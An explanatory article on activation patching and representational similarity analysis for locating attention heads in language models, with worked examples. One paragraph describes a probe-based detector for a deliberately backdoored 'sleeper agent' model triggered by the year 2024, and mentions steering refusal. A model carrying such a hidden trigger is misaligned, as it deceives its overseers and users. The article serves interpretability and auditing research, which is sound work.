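# Activation patching and representational similarity as ways of locating components in language models

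## Whether a component matters and what it encodes

Activation patching and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are two methods for finding the internal parts of a language model related to a given task. Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. RSA records a part's activity on many prompts, without altering it, and checks whether prompts that share a concept, such as "opposite of", produce similar activity. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) applied both methods to four language models in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, and the methods picked out nearly separate sets of parts.

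### From prompt to answer

A language model predicts text one token, a word or a fragment of a word, at a time. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, which share the same basic layout. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the larger Llama 2 70B has 80.

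Many researchers describe this layout in the terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) of the AI company Anthropic set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts out as the vector for that token. Every layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Nothing overwrites the stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. At the last token of the prompt, and leaving out some rescaling, the sum grows like this:

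$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron) that processes each token position separately. The terms $a_{\ell j}$ are the outputs of the layer's attention heads.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives every token up to the current one a weight, adds up vectors computed from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

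$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so a researcher can separate out what any one of them contributes. There are many to choose from: 448 in GPT-J and 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, so earlier words can affect the prediction only if some attention head carries information from them to that position. This is why most of the experiments below focus on each head's output at the last token.

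The usual test material is the few-shot prompt, a handful of solved examples followed by an unsolved one:

hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?

The prompt never names the task, so a model that continues with "dirty" has picked up the relation from the examples, which is called in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only questions that a model answered correctly after ten examples. Without any examples, GPT-J got only 5.5% of these questions right, averaged over six tasks such as antonyms, plurals and capital cities.

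### Two questions about one head

For the antonym prompt above, one can ask whether changing a head's output changes the answer, and whether the head's output is organised by concept. The second question can be tested by comparing the head's outputs on three prompts: an antonym prompt in English, an antonym prompt in French and an English prompt about plurals. The head groups these prompts by concept if its outputs on the two antonym prompts are the most similar, and by language if its outputs on the two English prompts are. Language is one aspect of the input format, which is the surface form of a prompt.

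Researchers have two basic tools for the causal question besides patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average value; if the answers get worse, the model needed that component. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during a run to change the output in a particular way.

The oldest tool for finding what a component encodes is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the prompt from the component's recorded activity. A property is decodable if the probe can predict it on new prompts. This is a weaker condition than the grouping that RSA tests for, because a probe can succeed when the classes separate along a single direction, even if the concept accounts for very little of how the head's output varies from prompt to prompt.

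The two questions have four possible combinations of answers, and there are real heads with each combination. The example in the first row comes from *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), which ranked heads by how much ablating them hurt performance on one type of question.

| Does changing the head change the answer? | Does its activity follow the concept? | Example |
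|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A head in Llama 3 8B whose removal hurts questions about digits, and whose output gives away the kind of digit question with 92% accuracy (Quirke) |
| Yes | Little | Function-vector (FV) heads, which have the largest effects under patching but whose summed output groups prompts mainly by format (Opiełka and colleagues) |
| Little | Yes | Concept-vector (CV) heads, whose output groups prompts by concept across formats but which patching does not pick out (Opiełka and colleagues) |
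| Little | Little | An ordinary head near the top of neither ranking; most heads in the same four models have a patching effect close to zero |

"Yes" and "no" mark the ends of a scale. FV heads carry information about the concept, mixed with information about the format. The first row also relies on a probe, so it shows decodability, not the stricter grouping by concept. "Matters" also has more than one meaning. Quirke distinguishes whether the model fails without a head from whether moving the head's activity into a different prompt transfers the task.

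### What people want located components for

Most practical uses of a model's internals start with finding the right component. The title of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, follows this order. But the two main uses, auditing and steering, need different kinds of evidence.

An auditor may want to detect something that a model's output does not show. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately made to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switches on harmful behaviour. The researchers recorded the residual stream on pairs of short exchanges, for instance "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They took the average difference between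 the yes and no versions as a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along it. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it more than 99% of the time. The detector only needs the information to be present in the model's activity, so the researchers did not have to show that the model uses that direction.

Steering requires a causal effect on the model's output. To control whether a model refuses a request, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors at many layers and token positions and kept the one that worked best at pushing the model towards or away from refusal. If they had chosen the layer and position where refusal was easiest to read from the activations, the vector might have done very little. An auditor can similarly be wrong to conclude from a readable sign of deception that the model is acting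 on it.

### Why one answer seemed enough

The two questions are different, but there were decent reasons for treating them as one. If patching in a head's output changes a wrong answer to the correct antonym, "dirty", that output must contain something that makes the later layers produce an antonym, and it is easy to conclude that the head encodes antonymy. Todd and colleagues reasoned this way. They averaged GPT-J's last-token vectors at layer 12 over many antonym prompts and added the average to prompts without examples. The model then produced antonyms with 24.3% accuracy, which they took as a sign that the vector "does encode the antonym task". In a loose sense it plainly does, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model would form a similar vector if the same task were given in French or as a multiple-choice question. We would want to know that before calling the vector a representation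 of the concept.

The field's vocabulary blurs the difference further. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) select heads purely by causal effect but describe them as the heads that "encode and transport" function vectors. Zhang and colleagues define locating as the search for parts that are responsible for a behaviour or that encode specific information, although they also warn that decodability is not causality. Barez and colleagues call an internal structure a "feature" only if it both predicts a concept and causally affects it. This standard is sensible, but it makes agreement between the two tests part of the definition.

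The linear representation hypothesis gives a theoretical reason as well. It holds that networks store many concepts as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that if a single direction encodes a feature, adding or subtracting that direction directly controls the feature. The same direction could then be used both to read the feature and to steer the model. Function vectors seemed to support this, since they still work in prompts that look very different from the ones they were extracted from. Opiełka and colleagues note that later papers often took this as evidence that function vectors encode the underlying concept. They call the assumption behind this the "single-circuit hypothesis", which says that the representations that stay the same across formats are also mainly responsible for in-context learning.

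The amount of computation also played a part. A causal test needs a separate run of the model for each component, whereas a researcher can record the activity of every component once and train probes on the recordings with little computation. Zhang and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers use probes to shortlist components and run causal tests only on those. The shortlist is only as good as the overlap between the components that matter and those with readable content, so a head that matters a great deal but has little readable content is never causally tested.

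Probing research had already given grounds for doubt between 2019 and 2021. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the early language model ELMo, then trained the same probes on a nonsense task in which every word had a random tag. A small neural-network probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the nonsense task (a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%). A probe can therefore do well by memorising words, which is a flaw in probes and not yet evidence that models leave information unused. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) came closer to such evidence. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these models with roughly 80% accuracy, where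 guessing gives 50%. Much of that information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started from. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of deleting information from BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. Probes could tell where phrases begin and end with 83–85% accuracy, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut it to 12%, although deleting an equal number of random directions also cut it to 56%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage to word prediction. Six is a small sample, but the phrase boundaries are a clear case of information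 that a probe could read and the rest of the network did not need.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information their probe found near the output was left over from that use. This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream, and earlier contributions stay in the sum until something cancels them. These early studies started from properties that a probe could read, and they examined vectors for whole words and sentences, not the outputs of single heads. They could find information that had no effect on the model's output, but they could not find a head that changes the answer while its own output sorts prompts by something other than the concept. Finding such a head requires first ranking heads by their effect on the answer.

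## Activation patching: finding the heads that change the answer

Activation patching produces such a ranking. It compares two runs of the same model, one on a clean prompt that shows the task and one on a corrupted prompt in which the pattern no longer holds. Opiełka and colleagues illustrate it with antonyms:

Clean prompt: hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?

Corrupted prompt: house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?

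Both prompts end with the same question, and the right answer to both is "dirty". But the corrupted examples have no relation for the model to pick up, so it gives "dirty" a lower probability. Patching looks for heads whose output from clean runs raises that probability again. For a single head it works like this:

1. Run the model on many clean antonym prompts, each with its own examples and final question. Record the head's output at the last token of each prompt and take the average.
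2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and note the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output at the last token with the average from step 1. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3.

The prompts in step 1 all end with different questions, so the average mostly captures what the head's outputs on antonym prompts have in common. It contains little information about any one answer, such as "dirty".

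Todd and colleagues write the procedure as follows. Let $P_t$ be the set of clean prompts for task $t$, and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. The average in step 1 is

$$\bar{a}^{t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

If $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$ after prompt $p$, the head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ is

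$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where ":=" marks the replacement. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these differences, first over the corrupted prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ of each task and then over the set of tasks $T$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde{P}_t|} \sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})$$

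Here is an example for one head, two tasks and four corrupted prompts. All the probabilities are invented.

| Task | Question and right answer | Probability before patching | Probability after patching | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | clean → dirty | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Antonym | tall → short | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Plural | cat → cats | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Plural | box → boxes | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

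The head's mean effect is 0.11 on antonyms and 0.01 on plurals, so its AIE is 0.06. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help with many of them, so a head that matters a lot for antonyms alone can rank low. Studies differ in what they average over. Todd and colleagues scored heads on open-ended English prompts, whereas Opiełka and colleagues averaged over every combination of concept and input format.

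### From the ranking to function vectors

Todd and colleagues corrupted their prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. They scored every head in GPT-J and kept the ten with the highest average indirect effect (AIE), most of which are in the early and middle layers. For larger models they kept more, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. At the last token, GPT-J's ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the solved examples, which is where one would look to identify the task.

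The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on clean prompts. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads,

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{t}_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They tried it on prompts with shuffled examples and on prompts with no examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

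| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus function vector | No examples | No examples plus function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The sum of ten chosen heads did far better than a simpler vector, the average of the whole residual stream at one layer, which raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5% over the same six tasks. The summed vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

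Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. If the vector simply raised the scores of certain words, it should work there too. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers further computation in the layers above, which produces the right word for the question.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads were the usual explanation of in-context learning before function vectors. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each head on induction by running the model on random sequences of 50 tokens repeated once and measuring how much attention the head gave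 to the token that should come next. The function vector score was the patching effect described above.

The top 2% of heads by patching score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores are still related, since in most of the models the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads had similarly high patching scores.

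This correlation affects ablation experiments, since removing the top induction heads also removes some heads with a strong patching effect. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top FV heads, and vice versa. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over all the tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the FV heads still hurt it badly. They had chosen the FV heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so the heads' effect is not limited to the tasks used to choose them.

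Which heads matter most depends on the behaviour being measured, and few-shot accuracy is only one of the behaviours that people call in-context learning. An older measure compares how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of a text. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

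Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models, an open family with intermediate versions available. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their patching scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that learning induction first helps these heads develop a better mechanism. The heads may instead do both jobs, but then it is hard to explain why removing FV heads with low induction scores hurts accuracy so much.

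### Different prompts, different heads

These experiments all gave the model solved examples, but a prompt can also state the task as an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city." Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the patching procedure to instructions. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they corrupted prompts by replacing the instruction with unrelated text: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks. The resulting function vectors raised accuracy on questions given alone from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

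But the heads were mostly different. Of the 20 top heads for examples and the 20 for instructions, only 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is larger than chance, but it is small for prompts that specify the same task. The scores were also lower for instructions, which suggests that more heads contribute. Davidson and colleagues then built vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt, using those heads' activity on the other kind. The vectors mostly worked better when the heads came from instructions and the activity from examples than the other way around. Heads that respond to instructions therefore seem to contribute a little to learning from examples, whereas many heads that matter for examples contribute little when the model is given instructions.

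Changing how heads are ranked also changes which ones are selected, even when the prompts stay the same. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) compared AIE with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the answer and passes credit for it back through the network. For LRP, the paper ranked heads by how much credit reached their attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". The two methods selected mostly different heads in Llama 3.2 3B, the model for which the paper maps both sets. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, function vectors built from the LRP heads outperformed those built from the AIE heads by up to 19 percentage points. LRP was also about 500 times faster.

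The advantage over AIE appeared when one set of heads had to serve every task. When Pham and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, the two methods did about equally well, so the result doesn't establish that AIE picks the wrong heads. They also found that the definition of the vector matters. Putting each head's average output back in its own place, instead of adding the sum at a single layer, improved accuracy by up to 16 points. "FV heads" therefore means the heads that score highest on a particular set of prompts with a particular measure, and quite different heads may be able to induce the same task.

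### Sufficient or necessary

A high AIE means that a head's clean output is enough to restore part of the right answer's probability, but not that the model needs that head. To test whether it does, one puts the head's corrupted output into a clean run and checks whether the answer gets worse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls patching in clean outputs denoising and patching in corrupted outputs noising, and uses two simple circuits to show that the two are not symmetric.

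Suppose that heads A and B both detect the antonym relation, and that a later layer acts as an OR gate, producing an antonym if it receives the signal from *either* of them. In the corrupted run, neither head sends the signal. Restoring either head alone brings back the answer, so denoising finds both. In the clean run, both heads send the signal. If we corrupt only one, the other still sends it and the answer does not change, so noising misses both.

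Now suppose the later layer needs the signal from both heads, which makes it an AND gate. In the corrupted run, restoring only A doesn't recover the answer because B's signal is still missing, and vice versa. Denoising therefore misses both heads, although the model cannot do the task without them. In the clean run, corrupting either head makes the answer wrong, so noising finds both.

| Circuit | Clean output of one head put into the corrupted run | Corrupted output of one head put into the clean run |
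|---|---|---|
| OR: either head is enough | Answer returns; finds A and B | Answer unchanged; misses A and B |
| AND: both heads are required | Answer still wrong; misses A and B | Answer breaks; finds A and B |

Heimersheim and Nanda expect both OR and AND patterns in real models. Few heads will behave exactly like logic gates, because real heads add to a sum and have graded effects. Heads that do the same job in parallel, including backup heads that take over when another head fails, act like an OR gate. A head that depends on an earlier one can act like an AND gate.

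Denoising can also make a late component appear responsible for work that earlier ones did. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activity is enough to restore the answer, because that activity already includes the head's contribution. Restoring only the head's output does nothing if the word "Peace" is still missing.

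AIE is a denoising score computed for one head at a time, so two heads that can restore the answer only together both score zero. A low AIE is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, and one would want to remove the head, or a group of heads, before concluding that it is. Yin and Steinhardt ran such ablations on FV heads and found that the heads that are good at restoring answers are also, as a group, heads that the model needs. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace most of a model's attention heads with a more efficient kind, so they had to know which ones the model could not do without. They describe patching in the noising direction, where a large drop marks a head as indispensable.

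### Attribution patching

Full patching requires a separate run for every head, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Attribution patching instead uses a gradient to estimate the effects of all the heads at once.

Let $M$ be the measure of the output, for instance the log-probability of the right answer, and treat it as a function of one head's output $a$ in the corrupted run. Patching changes that output by $\delta$, the clean value minus the corrupted one. The true effect is

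$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

A Taylor expansion writes this as

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes with each number in the head's output, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as that output changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every head, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of heads.

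The estimate is good if the output changes roughly linearly with the patch, but it can be far off if the response curves. Suppose that a model is choosing between two answers and $M$ is the probability of the right one. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the right answer starts 4 logits behind, its probability is about 2%. A patch that closes the gap raises that probability to 50%, but the slope at the starting point predicts a rise of only 7 percentage points.

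Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% of the range of true effects (Gemma 2 2B comparing numbers) and 69% (Pythia 410M recalling facts). Most of the error came from the way later layers respond to the patch. In GPT-2, a head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by full patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Even so, attribution patching recovered 95% of the top 20 heads on that task. Calculating the second term of the expansion helps when enough compute is available. On the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the error from 20% to 8%.

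Other tests have found worse agreement with full patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components and got a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation in one model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, trace some failures to saturated attention. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its inputs barely move the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even when a full patch would completely redirect the head's attention.

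Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) traced 80% of the total error in GPT-2 to four components. This favours using attribution patching to narrow down the candidates, then running full patches on a limited number of heads, including some that attribution patching ranks low.

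### Corruption, metric and position

The patching score of a head depends on three choices that have little to do with the head itself.

The first is how to corrupt the prompt. Patching can only find components that deal with the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", changing the landmark to the Louvre locates the components that identify the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates those that track the language. In the antonym example, both prompts are in English and have the same layout, so a head that carried only the language or the layout would have nothing to restore and should score close to zero.

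In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the type of corruption matters. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary" and earlier research had identified the heads GPT-2 small uses. One type of corruption swapped a name, and the other added random noise to the vector for that name. When they measured the effect by probability, swapping found three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Adding noise found two of the first group and one of the second. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping.

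The choice of metric matters because probability does not rise evenly with the logits. When there are two possible answers, a head that adds 2 logits to the right one raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.8% if it started 6 logits behind, but from 27% to 73% if it started 1 behind. An AIE averages such probability differences, so prompts on which the model was already close to the right answer can dominate it. Measuring probability can also hide heads that work against the right answer, because a probability near zero has little room to fall. In the experiment with swapped names, probability detected one of the two known heads of this kind, while the logit difference between the two names detected both.

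Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for this reason. But it requires a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one, and "house → cold, eagle → small" has no obvious one. The log-probability of the right answer would be a reasonable substitute, since it needs no wrong answer and flattens out only when the model is already nearly certain.

The third choice is which token positions to patch. AIE replaces a head's output only at the last token. In the sentences about John and Mary, one of the heads that detect repetition acts at the second "John", several tokens before the end, so a last-token patch would miss that contribution, however much the answer depended on it. Zhang and Nanda could detect such heads because they patched every position at once.

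### Patching a single direction

A head's output can carry several kinds of information at once, so it is tempting to patch only the part that seems to hold the concept. One picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces the activity along it, leaving the rest alone. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the projections of two activity vectors on $v$, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\, v$$

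Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer in just the expected way even though the model does not use $v$ to represent the concept. Two unrelated directions are enough to produce the illusion. The first is *disconnected*: activity along it differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model responds to it. The second is *dormant*: it could change the answer, but both prompts produce the same activity along it. Now let $v$ point halfway between them:

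$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left( v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}} \right)$$

Suppose the two prompts differ by 4 units along the disconnected direction. Their projections on $v$ then differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds 2 units along each of the two directions. The change along the disconnected direction has no effect, but the change along the dormant direction produces a value that neither prompt produced, and this changes the answer.

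This happens in practice. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a direction that encodes the order of the names in the John and Mary sentences. They found one in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, yet patching it changed the model's output. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the output most, because the search doesn't rule out dormant directions.

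Patching the whole output of a component avoids this problem. It copies the activity along every direction, including the dormant one, where the two prompts have the same value, so patching both unrelated directions in the example would leave the answer unchanged. AIE scores come from whole-head patches, which cannot separate the different kinds of information in a head's output. A head that carries both the concept and the input format therefore gets a single score for both.

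## Representational similarity analysis: finding the heads that encode a concept

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can separate the concept from the input format, while a patching score combines the two. A researcher varies the concept and the format independently, then checks whether a head's outputs are more similar for inputs that share the concept or for inputs that share the format.

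The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare brain activity with computational models. A brain scanner measures small blocks of tissue, an electrode records single cells and a model has artificial units, and it is hard to know which of these should correspond to which. So within each system, they computed how different the patterns of activity were for every pair of stimuli and put the differences in a table. If a brain region and a model have processed the same pictures, their tables have the same rows and columns and can be compared even though the raw activity has no common units.

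Attention heads pose a similar problem because two heads may encode the same concept along entirely different directions. A table of how similar a head's activity is across pairs of prompts removes this difference. Researchers can also compare the table with the hypothesis that prompts with the same concept produce similar activity, since that hypothesis can be written as a table too.

### The concept score

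Opiełka and colleagues used 1,050 prompts: seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, in three input formats, with 50 prompts for each combination. For one head, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the head's output at the last token. Call the output for prompt $i$ $v_i$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. These values form the similarity matrix $S$.
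3. Build the design matrix $D$, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Take the entries below the diagonal of both matrices. The entries above it are duplicates, and the diagonal only compares each prompt with itself. This leaves 550,725 pairs.
5. Rank the entries of each matrix from lowest to highest, giving tied entries their average rank, and correlate the two sets of ranks. The result is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$.

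In symbols,

$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}, \qquad \text{concept score} = \rho\big(\text{lower}(S),\ \text{lower}(D)\big)$$

Rank correlation suits this comparison because the design matrix predicts only which pairs should be more similar, not by how much. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) recommends it for this reason.

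Changing the design matrix changes the hypothesis being tested. With a 1 for every pair of prompts in the same format, the same calculation gives a format score. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier version of this work, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) built design matrices for five attributes, including the language of the answer and whether the answer already appears in the prompt. Such matrices can separate two attributes only if the attributes vary independently. In that study's antonym, category and translation tasks, every multiple-choice prompt contained the right option and required a letter as its answer, while every open-ended prompt required a word that the model had to produce itself. On those tasks alone, the matrices for question type, response type and source of the answer are identical, so a high score on one could reflect any of the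 three.

Where one records a head's output also matters. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) record it just before the matrix $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream. This matrix can stretch some directions more than others, so similarities between the recorded outputs may differ from similarities between the vectors that later layers receive.

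### Two heads and four prompts

Four prompts can illustrate what raises the concept score: antonyms in English, antonyms in French, plurals in English and plurals in French. Suppose that a head has one direction for each concept and one for each language, all orthogonal and of length 1. Head A writes 3 units along the prompt's concept direction and 1 unit along its language direction. Head B does the reverse.

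Every output then has a squared length of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. For Head A, the outputs for two prompts have a cosine similarity of 9/10 if the prompts share only the concept and 1/10 if they share only the language. For Head B, these values are swapped. For both heads, the similarity is 0 if the prompts share neither.

| Pair of prompts | Design matrix (rank) | Head A similarity (rank) | Head B similarity (rank) |
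|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym English, antonym French | 1 (5.5) | 0.9 (5.5) | 0.1 (3.5) |
| Plural English, plural French | 1 (5.5) | 0.9 (5.5) | 0.1 (3.5) |
| Antonym English, plural English | 0 (2.5) | 0.1 (3.5) | 0.9 (5.5) |
| Antonym French, plural French | 0 (2.5) | 0.1 (3.5) | 0.9 (5.5) |
| Antonym English, plural French | 0 (2.5) | 0 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| Antonym French, plural English | 0 (2.5) | 0 (1.5) | 0 (1.5) |

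The average rank is 3.5. To get the correlation, subtract 3.5 from every rank, multiply the results pair by pair, and divide the sum of the products by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. For Head A,

$$\rho_A = \frac{2 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2}{\sqrt{12 \cdot 16}} = \frac{12}{13.86} \approx 0.87$$

For Head B, the two same-concept pairs have exactly the average rank and contribute nothing. The same-language pairs contribute −2 each and the last two pairs +2 each, so

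$$\rho_B = \frac{0 + 0 - 2 - 2 + 2 + 2}{\sqrt{12 \cdot 16}} = 0$$

Yet Head B's output is enough to tell antonyms from plurals. Subtracting the amount along the plural direction from the amount along the antonym direction gives +1 for both antonym prompts and −1 for both plural prompts, so a linear probe could identify the concept every time. The score is 0 because the language affects the similarities much more than the concept does.

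The example also shows the advantage of using ranks. If both heads added the same 10 units in some unrelated direction on every prompt, all the similarities would rise above 0.9, but their order and the two scores would stay the same.

### The highest possible score

Real heads cannot reach a rank correlation of 1 with the design matrix, even if every same-concept pair is more similar than every other pair. The design matrix has only two values, so its ranks contain large groups of ties, whereas the similarities of real outputs almost never tie exactly.

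To find the ceiling, let $p$ be the fraction of pairs that share a concept. Divide the similarity ranks by the number of pairs, so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1, and call the result $U$. Ranking the entries of the design matrix only rescales its two values, so we can use 0 and 1 directly. In the best case, $D = 1$ for exactly the top fraction $p$ of the ranks. The average of $U$ over those pairs is $1 - p/2$, which gives a covariance of

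$$\mathrm{Cov}(U, D) = p\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) - \frac{p}{2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

The standard deviation of $U$ is $1/\sqrt{12}$ and that of $D$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both gives

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For seven concepts with 150 prompts each, 78,225 of the 550,725 pairs share a concept. This makes $p$ about 0.142 and the ceiling about 0.60. A concept score of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum. (Head A's 0.87 is slightly above the ceiling of 0.83 for six untied pairs, because its similarities contain ties of their own.)

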